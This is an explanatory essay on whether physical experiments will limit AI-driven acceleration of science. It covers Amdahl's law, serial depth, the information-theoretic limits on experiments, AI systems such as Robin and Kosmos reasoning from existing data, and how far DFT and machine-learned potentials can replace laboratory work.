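# Simulation, self-driving laboratories and cloud laboratories as replies to the experimental bottleneck objection

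## What is the experimental bottleneck objection, and how do its critics reply?

AI systems now do much of the desk work of science, such as searching the literature, proposing hypotheses, writing code and analysing data. Many people in the AI industry therefore expect research as a whole to speed up greatly. The usual objection is that most sciences also need physical experiments, which take time, money and equipment however good the thinking becomes. The limit these requirements place on the speed of research is called the experimental bottleneck.

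In its strongest form the objection grants nearly everything that enthusiasts say about AI. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, starts from the premise that machines are better, faster and cheaper than people at almost every scientific task a computer can carry out, and asks what would limit science then. There is an obvious rejoinder, which DeBardeleben takes up: machines that good would also be better at deciding what to test and at checking the results. DeBardeleben agrees that they would help with both, but replies that "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." If nobody has measured how long a new alloy survives in a reactor, and nothing already known settles the matter, somebody has to put the alloy in a reactor and wait. (The clause about what is already known carries a lot of weight here, and much of the dispute is about how often it holds.)

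DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but only two fit into the available instrument's schedule. If the agents proposed 100,000 compositions instead, there would still be instrument time for only two.

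Mathematics is the standard exception, because a computer can both generate a candidate and check it. DeBardeleben describes a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, after posing about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model. Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics with medicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A mathematical check costs next to nothing and often gives an immediate result, whereas each biomedical test is slow and costly, and still only partly informative.

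### Where the objection comes from

Some people who press the objection build laboratory automation themselves. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, argues that AI has already sped up the design of molecules and that the bottleneck is now making and testing them. Many molecules take months or years to synthesise, and the ones that AI models score highest often disappoint once made. Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, calls this the "execution gap". As a graduate student, Coley worked on a robotic platform that made drug molecules using reactions an AI had designed, and reports that the platform worked only within narrow limits.

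Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists the delays in biology research. Researchers have to culture cell lines, ship samples, queue for sequencing machines and spend many months breeding mice to the right genotype. Some disease models give no meaningful reading until the animals have grown old, and failed experiments have to be run again. Blekhman also includes delays outside the experiments themselves, such as the 12 to 18 months from grant application to award, ethics approvals, legal agreements between universities, visas and peer review. Faster laboratory robots would not shorten these delays, so part of Blekhman's case would hold even if the experimental bottleneck disappeared.

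The most cited statement of the limits comes from an optimist. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, names five factors that would hold back even an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner:

- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to come in sequence because each builds on the last. A large project may therefore have an "irreducible minimum" duration.
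- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems, where a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
- Constraints from humans, such as the law on clinical trials or people's unwillingness to change their habits.
- Physical laws, for example the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation needs.

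The speed of the outside world and the need for data make up the experimental bottleneck proper. Blekhman's committees belong under constraints from humans.

Some evidence suggests that experiments are already holding scientists back. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44 percent of these scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The study recruited its scientists through online panels, so heavy AI users may be over-represented. The backlog would also be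 expected to grow whenever producing hypotheses speeds up more than testing them, so its growth shows where work is waiting but gives very little indication of how much faster research could go.

### Three ways for experiments to be slow

"Experiments are slow" can mean several things. One is that the turnaround time, the time from deciding on an experiment to having its result, is long. For example, a laboratory may be trying to improve an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. For each variant, the staff build a piece of DNA, insert it into bacteria, let the bacteria grow and measure the enzyme they make. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty estimates that the DNA work alone takes up to a week, since it has several steps and each takes from a few hours to a day. If the whole cycle takes a week, the turnaround time is one week.

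Suppose that the laboratory handles 96 variants side by side. Its throughput, the number of experiments it completes per unit of time, is then 96 a week. Suppose also that the staff need ten rounds to reach a good enzyme, because they must see how each round's variants did before choosing which to build next. The project's serial depth, the number of experiments that must follow one another because each depends on the last result, is then ten. The project takes at least ten weeks, which is the serial depth multiplied by the turnaround time.

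A second set of equipment would double the throughput to 192 a week, but the project would still take ten weeks unless the extra variants saved a round. A faster-growing organism would shorten each round. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, divides about every 20 minutes at best. McCarty points to a salt-marsh species that divides every 9.4 minutes, and estimates that bacteria growing twice as fast would take a day or two off an experiment. If each round took five days instead of seven, the project would take 50 days rather than 70. Better reasoning could reduce the serial depth. If the staff, or an AI, could learn enough from each round to finish in four rounds, the project would produce the enzyme in four weeks with the original bacteria. Human cells divide about once a day, so each round would take longer and eliminating one would save more time.

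### Amdahl's law

The objection has a standard piece of arithmetic behind it. Amdahl's law, which dates from a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by the factor

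S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time that doesn't change, and p/s is the time the sped-up part now takes. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies the same upper limit to tasks in which AI agents do the routine part and a person must do the rest.

In a 100-day research project with 40 days of thinking (reading, planning, analysis) and 60 days of experiments, p is 0.4. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the 40 days become 4, the project takes 64 days and S is 1.56. Infinitely fast thinking would save only those last 4 days, cutting the project to 60 days and raising S to 1.67.

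Blekhman's own example gives a smaller gain. If literature review and hypothesis generation take 5 percent of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. But the 5 percent is an assumption, and it leaves out data analysis and coding, where AI also helps. The result depends heavily on the share of project time that AI can speed up. If thinking took 90 percent of the time, speeding it up could make the project at most ten times faster.

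*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer architecture, notes that the law assumes a fixed split between the two parts of the work. Applied to research, this means that better thinking does not shorten the 60 days of experiments. Critics of the objection reject this assumption. If thinking took no time and better planning made half of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take 30 days and be 3.3 times faster instead of 1.67. For the project to be ten times faster, the experiments would have to shrink from 60 days to 10.

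### The replies

The critics mostly accept that speeding up one part of a task speeds up the whole task by a smaller factor. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, illustrates this on a page about the question *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* In its example, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, making it only 2.5 times faster overall. The page then argues that research is less rigid than shopping, because thinking can replace some of the experiments. Together, this page and others offer six main ways around the bottleneck.

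- Reason better from existing data. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement cites general relativity, which waited until the eclipse of 1919 for a test on new observations although it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. A short question-and-answer page, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, adds that people often extract far less from an experiment than they could.
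- Simulate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, holds that good simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics.
- Choose experiments better. If experiments are what is scarce, the same paper argues, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour on designing the most useful ones. Amodei makes a milder version of the point in a footnote: learn more from the first round, so that the second can narrow in on the key questions.
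- Automate the bench. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out. (Coley and others say "autonomous laboratory".) *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) foresees a potential 100-fold acceleration of discovery from greater autonomy, with years of manual iteration in drug discovery shrinking to weeks.
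- Run experiments in parallel. The supplement suggests replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick and less reliable ones, or running several complicated tests at once and letting the AI untangle the data.
- Rent or build capacity. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose users submit experiments remotely and receive data back. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) urges public research bodies to rent out bench space and experimental run-time, and governments to fund automated laboratories. Building takes time, though, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* allows that some technologies may not speed up until the infrastructure for their experiments exists.

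The replies address different causes of delay. Reasoning, simulation and careful choice of experiments reduce the number needed, and sometimes the number that must be done one after another. Running experiments in parallel and adding capacity raise throughput. Robots also raise throughput, and they shorten turnaround time wherever a sample would otherwise wait for a person. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, acknowledges that robots don't make cells grow faster. To shorten that part of the turnaround time, a laboratory needs a different test or organism.

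Blekhman supports the objection with the case of Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules is the AI that designs the drugs. Much of the speed came from having an animal facility in the building, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman fairly concludes that the AI did not produce the speed-up. But the case also counts against the objection, because it suggests that a good deal of ordinary turnaround time is spent on waiting and paperwork rather than biology, and that a determined organisation can remove those delays.

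### The strong claim and the weak claim

Defenders of fast progress differ in how much they claim. The strong claim is that, with enough intelligence, experiments would no longer limit the pace of research. Few people assert this outright, but some doubt the opposite view. In a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks, given many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. That is a fair challenge to anyone who calls a particular delay permanent, but it doesn't establish that every bottleneck has a way round it. Somebody still has to make DeBardeleben's missing measurement or find an equivalent in old data.

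Most of the serious defences amount to the weak claim that the constraint loosens enough to allow a large speed-up. The supplement concludes only that the constraint is probably "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that serial experiments, drug trials and laboratory equipment would all slow progress, but still finds a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not. It argues partly that overall progress does not have to move at the speed of the slowest field, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics made none. This may well be right about overall progress, but it does not settle when new medicines will arrive.

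Amodei holds the weak claim about biology, accepting the constraint but still expecting roughly tenfold acceleration. He explains in his essay that he does not expect a hundredfold because experiments have a certain latency and researchers must repeat them some irreducible number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. This amounts to turnaround time multiplied by serial depth, though Amodei does not use those terms.

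Amodei and Blekhman disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Blekhman means today's tools, which read and analyse, while Amodei means a "virtual biologist" that also directs experiments and invents new methods of measurement, and so affects the 60 days at the bench as well as the other 40. Blekhman also applies Amdahl's law to the length of a single project, whereas Amodei's tenfold figure is a rate of discovery across a whole field. A field can make discoveries ten times as often without any project finishing sooner, if ten times as many projects run side by side and don't have to wait for one another's results. Amodei thinks that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent in this way. Each project would still need its 60 days at the bench, so the field would need ten times as many benches unless the experiments themselves shrink.

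## Could better reasoning make many experiments unnecessary?

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good enough reasoner could often skip a test because old observations already contain the answer. Where they don't, it might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or leave the question open and build something that works whatever the answer is. Their example of the last approach is the GPS satellites, whose designers, they say, programmed in one clock that followed Einstein's theory and another that did not.

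They also compare software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because a failed attempt costs almost nothing, while the builders of a probe put great effort into getting it right before launch. This seems right, and it implies that the number of experiments in a field depends partly on how expensive thinking is. If thinking became nearly free, biologists could plan more like probe engineers. (Building for every possibility has less scope. A satellite has room for a second clock, but a chemist with ten theories of why a drug damages the liver may find that the ten remedies conflict.)

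Medicine offers some support for the claim about old observations. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recounts how Don Swanson proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication directly connected fish oil with the disease, but Swanson linked separate sets of papers that both discussed blood viscosity. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Scientists understood its molecular action well by 2010, but took another ten years to discover, by mass screening, that the same action protects hearing. Both successes were picked out in hindsight, though, and the literature must also contain many connections that look just as promising and lead nowhere.

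### Relativity and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, which by their count waited eight years to be tested at the 1919 eclipse. They say the wait held up no real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already settled the matter for careful thinkers. In their view, scientists insist on new observations mainly to guard against hindsight bias and cheating, and a better reasoner would not need that safeguard. They add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested the theory in under a day by comparing clocks on satellites.

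Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. The eight years are right only if one counts from 1911, when he first calculated how far the sun should bend starlight. That calculation gave half the value of the finished theory, so anyone who had trusted it and skipped the test would have been wrong by a factor of two. But Einstein corrected his prediction by further reasoning, without eclipse data, so the episode still shows how much reasoning can do.

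Einstein also needed the right data. Astronomers had spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit, and general relativity accounted for the part of its motion that Newton's theory couldn't explain, without any adjustable parameters. A biologist's explanation of why a drug failed usually has many adjustable parts, so many different explanations will fit the existing data.

The Human Genome Project is a weaker example. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show clever people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. The project was due to take 15 years and $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, which makes it about 15 percent faster than planned. More impressively, researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, at a rate at least five times the earlier average. But they did this with better methods and equipment, and they still had to read the DNA, so the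 case is evidence that people can make measurements faster.

### How many tests a perfect reasoner needs

Information theory sets a limit on how many experiments better reasoning can eliminate. Suppose a problem has 1,024 equally likely explanations, and each test gives a yes-or-no answer that is never wrong. A series of *k* tests can produce at most 2^*k* different patterns of answers. Giving every explanation its own pattern therefore takes at least ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. A lucky guess can identify the right explanation sooner, but no strategy averages fewer than ten tests.

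A poor strategy can take far longer. Somebody who checks the explanations one at a time will need about 512 tests on average. Somebody who can always find a test to which half of the remaining explanations predict "yes" will need ten. The information from a test, in bits, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

where *q* is the probability of a yes. An even split gives one full bit, while a test that singles out one explanation in 1,024 gives about 0.011. So a good reasoner can do about fifty times better than a plodding one here, provided that tests with even splits exist. King describes an early machine built on this principle, the robot Adam, which investigated yeast genes by choosing experiments to discriminate among competing hypotheses. (How much such algorithms save in practice is a later subject.)

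Reasoning can also sharpen the prior, meaning the probabilities that a researcher assigns to the explanations before testing. If existing knowledge rules out all but 32 of the explanations, five tests are enough. If it only gives one explanation a probability of one half, the researcher can test that one first and will need about six tests on average, or about eleven if that explanation is wrong.

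The minimum of ten depends on the kind of test. An instrument that distinguishes 32 outcomes instead of two could find the answer in two measurements. Ten tests fixed in advance could also run at the same time, reducing the serial depth to one. Errors raise the minimum. If each yes-or-no answer is wrong a tenth of the time, a researcher who wants to be nearly certain needs about 19 tests on average.

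Reasoning alone cannot settle which of two hypotheses is true if both predict the existing data equally well. By Bayes' rule, data change the odds between two hypotheses only if one made those data more probable than the other did. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a historical example. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz explained the result by proposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether, and Einstein later explained it without the ether. A physicist could prefer Einstein's account for its simplicity, but that preference belongs to the prior and gets no support from the 1887 result. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, also concludes that AI cannot reach scientific truth by computation alone, citing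 Gödel's incompleteness theorems among other things, though the simpler argument from Bayes' rule seems sufficient.

Published papers are also a flawed basis for a prior, because they leave out most failures. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses. The model's suggestions for making new vanadium selenite compounds did better than those of experienced chemists. This is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, since old data did hold useful answers, but those data were in laboratory notebooks, not in the published literature. Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 leading AI models for hypotheses in two scientific fields and found that the models converged on similar ideas. If that is typical, running thousands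 of copies may widen the search less than hoped.

### What AI systems have found in existing data

Robin, a system of AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse, is an example where the number of drugs tested in the laboratory is known. Ghareeb and colleagues gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin used the literature to propose helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and it ranked 30 existing drugs that might do this. The team tested the top five and reported one main hit, a compound called Y-27632. Robin used the results to propose more drugs. The team tested ten of them, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

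That makes at least two hits among 15 candidates. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives ten drugs for the first round instead of five, which would make it two among 20. The two hits are not fully independent, because both drugs block the same enzyme and Robin's search had already found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps these cells. Working out how many tests the reasoning saved would also require the hit rate in the same assay for drugs chosen by experts or at random.

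The data analysis was less reliable than the choice of drugs. In the 2025 preprint, Robin's analysis showed ripasudil increasing debris clearance 7.5-fold, while a human analysis showed 1.75-fold. Later coverage gives 1.89-fold for Robin's analysis. The version *Nature* published in May 2026 adds validation in primary human retinal cells. Nobody has yet shown that the drug helps patients, and Nature Asia notes that it would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team does not regard the discovery as a bold leap like those AI has made in Go.

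Google's Co-Scientist, described in a *Nature* paper published on the same day, uses several agents to generate, debate and rank hypotheses. It proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them acted against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes this as more than hypothesis generation but much less than a new treatment. Experts guided the validation and tested only selected candidates, so the successes don't show how often Co-Scientist's suggestions are right.

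Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, comes closer to a pure test of reasoning from existing data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers, about 1,500 in an average run. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. Overall, 79.4 percent were accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent for data analysis and 82.1 percent for claims from the literature, but only 57.9 percent for statements that interpreted the two together, which are the kind that would have to replace experiments.

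Mitchener and colleagues also describe seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings that Kosmos had not seen. Experts corroborated all seven by independent analysis, which is different from testing a prediction at the bench. In one case Kosmos examined chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. The original researchers had also emphasised recycling. But the dataset recorded the amount of each chemical at only one point in time. Kosmos had done nearly all of the available reasoning, but ruling out new production would still require another experiment to measure how fast the chemicals were being made.

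In an outside audit, *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) re-analysed three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology and judged one well supported, one uncertain and one false. The supported finding was that the activity of the gene CDO1 predicted how strongly breast cancer cells responded to radiation, though a second gene in the same hypothesis failed. The false hypothesis rested on only four cell lines. With so few, even a perfect rank correlation would turn up by chance one time in twelve, so those data could hardly have settled the question, however good the reasoning. The audit used the same datasets as Kosmos, so even the CDO1 result still needs to be tested on new data.

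### Are major discoveries limited by intelligence?

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, thinks the emphasis on experimental capacity is misplaced. "Most Nobel Prize–level discoveries are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited," Beam says in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Beam argues that most biology Nobels have gone to people who connected previously separate areas, and that brute force produces a slightly better drug rather than a breakthrough. Coley, the MIT chemical engineer, regards experiment as the final test, and the disappointing record of AI's top-scoring molecules supports that view.

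Both could be right, since Beam is talking about where great ideas come from and Coley about how anyone finds out whether they are true. Lila itself runs a laboratory. Beam's claim also weakens the bottleneck objection less than it first appears to, because most research is not Nobel-level and many laboratories are trying to make a slightly better drug. And some Nobel-level discoveries began with a measurement that no theorist had asked for. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists resisted the finding for years, so intelligence was scarce there too, but better reasoning from the accepted theory would have led away from the discovery.

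### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a direct test of reasoning from old data: train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can rediscover general relativity. Similar tests have mostly failed so far, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of the photon, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without making progress.

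These failures are weak evidence about the best current models, because the historical models are far smaller. Hugging Face's description of one version of Hla's model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists 3.29 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens (fragments of words) of pre-1900 text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text. Some later text slipped through the filter, however, and the model can name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. If a model with such a leak appeared to rediscover a later finding, it might have learned the finding from the leaked text.

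Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects language models to fail the test at any size. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to find his theory by spotting patterns, and could not have deduced it because the axioms were new. Zahavy allows that a language model might derive the consequences of axioms it was given, but calls it "structurally incapable" of inventing them. An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each.

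But that model was built for orbital mechanics, and "structurally incapable" is a strong phrase for an argument that rests on one historical case. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan calls the result a real conceptual advance, though one that drew on ideas already in the literature. The 1911 test may be hard to run fairly. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text, so a model that knew nothing after 1911 but reasoned as well as today's best would probably have to learn to reason from something other than old books.

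## How far can simulation replace experiments on materials and molecules?

The case for simulation starts from the known physical laws that govern electrons and atomic nuclei. Paul Dirac remarked in 1929 that these laws covered all of chemistry in principle, and that the difficulty lay in solving the equations. A large enough computer might therefore predict how a molecule or a crystal behaves without anyone making it. This is a kind of reasoning from old data, since the laws summarise many past experiments.

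Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech who builds neural networks for physical simulation, thinks AI can do most for science through simulation. Anandkumar argues that models able to simulate physics at every scale would reduce the number of tests needed, whereas an AI that only proposes ideas increases it. Today's simulators may also be worse than they need to be, because universities seldom reward the tedious work of combining approximations that each cover one narrow domain, and companies build only what their own products require. Plentiful AI labour could do the work of combining them.

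### Why nobody solves the equations exactly

The central equation is Schrödinger's. Its solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Suppose a computer allows each coordinate of each electron only ten values. One electron has three coordinates, so storing its wavefunction requires 10³ numbers. A water molecule, with ten electrons, requires 10³⁰, and benzene, with 42, requires 10¹²⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With this method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle one more electron.

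Coupled cluster, chemists' standard method for accurate calculations, usually predicts energies to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) of experiment for small, well-behaved molecules. For comparison, breaking a typical carbon–carbon bond takes about 85 kcal/mol. But the computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long.

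Density functional theory, or DFT, is the usual compromise. It replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. On the ten-point grid, the density needs only 10³ numbers, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density in principle determines the energy exactly. However, one part of the energy has no known usable formula: the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for how electrons avoid one another. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, note that users have to choose among hundreds of approximations to it.

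A DFT calculation runs as follows:

1. The user enters the elements and the positions of the atoms, and picks a functional. For a crystal, the smallest repeating unit is enough.
2. The program starts from a rough electron density and works out the forces that an electron would feel in it.
3. It solves a simpler, one-electron version of Schrödinger's equation under those forces, which gives a new density.
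4. It repeats the two previous steps until the density stops changing.
5. It reports the total energy and the force on each atom. Usually it then shifts the atoms in the direction of the forces and starts again, until the forces vanish.

Researchers derive most other properties, such as stiffness and vibrations, from these energies and forces. The computation required by the simpler functionals grows as the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms multiplies it by eight. For the more accurate "hybrid" functionals, it grows as the fourth power or faster.

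### How large the errors are

DFT is very good at predicting shapes. In the comparisons by Luise and colleagues, common functionals typically get the bond lengths of light molecules right to about a hundredth of an ångström, while a typical bond is one to two ångströms long. Energies are harder to predict. A compound's formation energy is the energy change when it forms from its elements, and a 2015 assessment of the Open Quantum Materials Database found that calculated values differed from measured ones by about 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom on average. Much of that difference may come from experimental error, because different measurements of the same compound also disagreed by about 0.08 eV per atom.

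The simpler functionals give inaccurate band gaps. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it determines whether a crystal is a metal, a semiconductor or an insulator. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 eV at room temperature, but a standard simple functional gives about 0.6 eV.

Reaction barriers matter most for anyone who wants to predict how fast something happens. A barrier is the energy that molecules must gain before they can react, and the rate depends on it exponentially:

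rate ∝ exp(−E / RT)

Here E is the barrier, T the temperature and R the gas constant. At room temperature RT is about 0.593 kcal/mol. If a calculation puts the barrier 1 kcal/mol too low, the predicted rate is too high by a factor of exp(1/0.593), or about 5.4. An error of 2 kcal/mol gives a factor of 29. The table applies the same formula to the average errors that Luise and colleagues report for a standard set of 76 barriers.

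| Functional | Cost grows with size as | Average barrier error (kcal/mol) | Resulting error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE (simple) | cube | 7.8 | about 560,000-fold |
| r²SCAN (simple, newer) | cube | 7.0 | about 140,000-fold |
| B3LYP (hybrid) | fourth power | 5.1 | about 5,500-fold |
| ωB97M-V (hybrid, newer) | fourth power | 1.3 | about 9-fold |
| Skala 1.1 (learned) | cube | 1.75 | about 19-fold |

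Simple functionals usually underestimate reaction barriers. With revPBE's average error, a reaction that is half finished after an hour would appear to be half finished after six milliseconds. But chemists often want a ranking rather than a rate. Errors for similar reactions tend to point the same way and partly cancel, so a functional that can't predict the speed of one catalyst can still identify the fastest of ten related ones. Errors also matter less at high temperatures. At 1,000 kelvin, an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the rate by a factor of only 1.7.

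### Functionals learned from data

Skala, the last row of the table, comes from Microsoft Research. Luise and colleagues trained a small neural network to supply the missing functional, using about 400,000 energy differences that they and others had computed with wavefunction methods, which require much more computation. In the first stage of training, the network received fixed electron densities from an older functional and learned to give the correct energies. In a shorter second stage, it trained on densities from its own calculations, because in real use the functional affects the density as well as the energy. Unlike hand-designed functionals that need little computation, the network can pass information between separate points in a molecule. Including this part of the network roughly halved the average error.

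Skala 1.1 has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol across a broad collection of 55 chemistry test sets, against 3.2 for the best hybrid in the comparison, and it ranks first on 32 of the 55. On graphics processors it needs at most about 30 percent more compute than r²SCAN, while hybrids need three to six times as much as Skala. Its average error for the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms is 0.92 kcal/mol on the better-behaved cases, within the 1 kcal/mol that chemists call chemical accuracy.

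That is an advance, because for decades chemists could get more accurate energies only by using more computing time. But the improvement is uneven. The newer hybrid in the table is still slightly more accurate on barriers, and Skala's average error is 12.7 kcal/mol on a set of problems in which functionals wrongly let an electron repel itself. Luise and colleagues found Skala about as good as established functionals for transition metals, which matter for catalysts, batteries and magnets. They say that getting accurate training data for the hardest metal compounds will need new methods.

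Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* reports that the simulation program CP2K now includes the Skala functional, and that work is under way to add it to VASP, a standard program for crystals. But The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft’s Skala AI Model Joins CP2K to Improve Quantum Mechanical Simulations* lists periodic solids and liquids as a future step. So Skala's results so far are for molecules, and searches for new crystals still mostly rely on older functionals.

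### Machine-learned potentials

Even fast DFT calculations are too slow to follow moving atoms for long. The program has to recalculate the forces every couple of femtoseconds of simulated time, so 100 picoseconds of simulated motion takes about 50,000 DFT calculations in a row. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) puts the routine limit at hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds.

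A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model that imitates DFT with a fraction of the computation. Its developers first collect DFT values for the energy, the force on every atom and the stress on the crystal in many atomic arrangements. Many of the leading models are trained on about 113 million arrangements from 6.6 million crystals. The model treats each atom as a point connected to its neighbours, typically those within six ångströms. It passes information along these connections a few times, assigns each atom a share of the energy, and adds up the shares. The force on an atom is the rate at which the total energy falls as that atom moves, so most models obtain it by differentiating the energy. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its energies, forces and stresses match the DFT values.

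The computing time for an interatomic potential grows in proportion to the number of atoms, because each atom in the model interacts only with nearby ones. Going from 100 atoms to 10,000 multiplies the computing time by 100 for a potential and by about a million for a DFT calculation. Even for small systems, potentials are usually faster by several orders of magnitude.

The standard test is Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard. *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes the task as relaxing each of 257,000 candidate crystals to a low-energy structure and predicting whether it is stable. A compound is unstable if its atoms could lower their total energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known compounds. The energy they would release is the compound's distance above the "convex hull", the line that joins the most stable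 combinations. A compound on the hull is stable, at least relative to the compounds that anyone has calculated.

In late November 2026, the model DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT led the leaderboard. Its average energy error was 0.017 eV per atom, and 93 percent of the crystals it labelled stable were stable. Random picks would be right about 15 percent of the time, so the model's picks are six times as likely to be right. In 2022, the potential M3GNet was right 44 percent of the time. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell 2023) reported F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) of 0.57 to 0.82 for potentials of this kind. The best score reached 0.925 by March 2025 and is now 0.935. Models have little room left to improve on this part of the test, and recent ones have improved more at predicting how crystals conduct heat.

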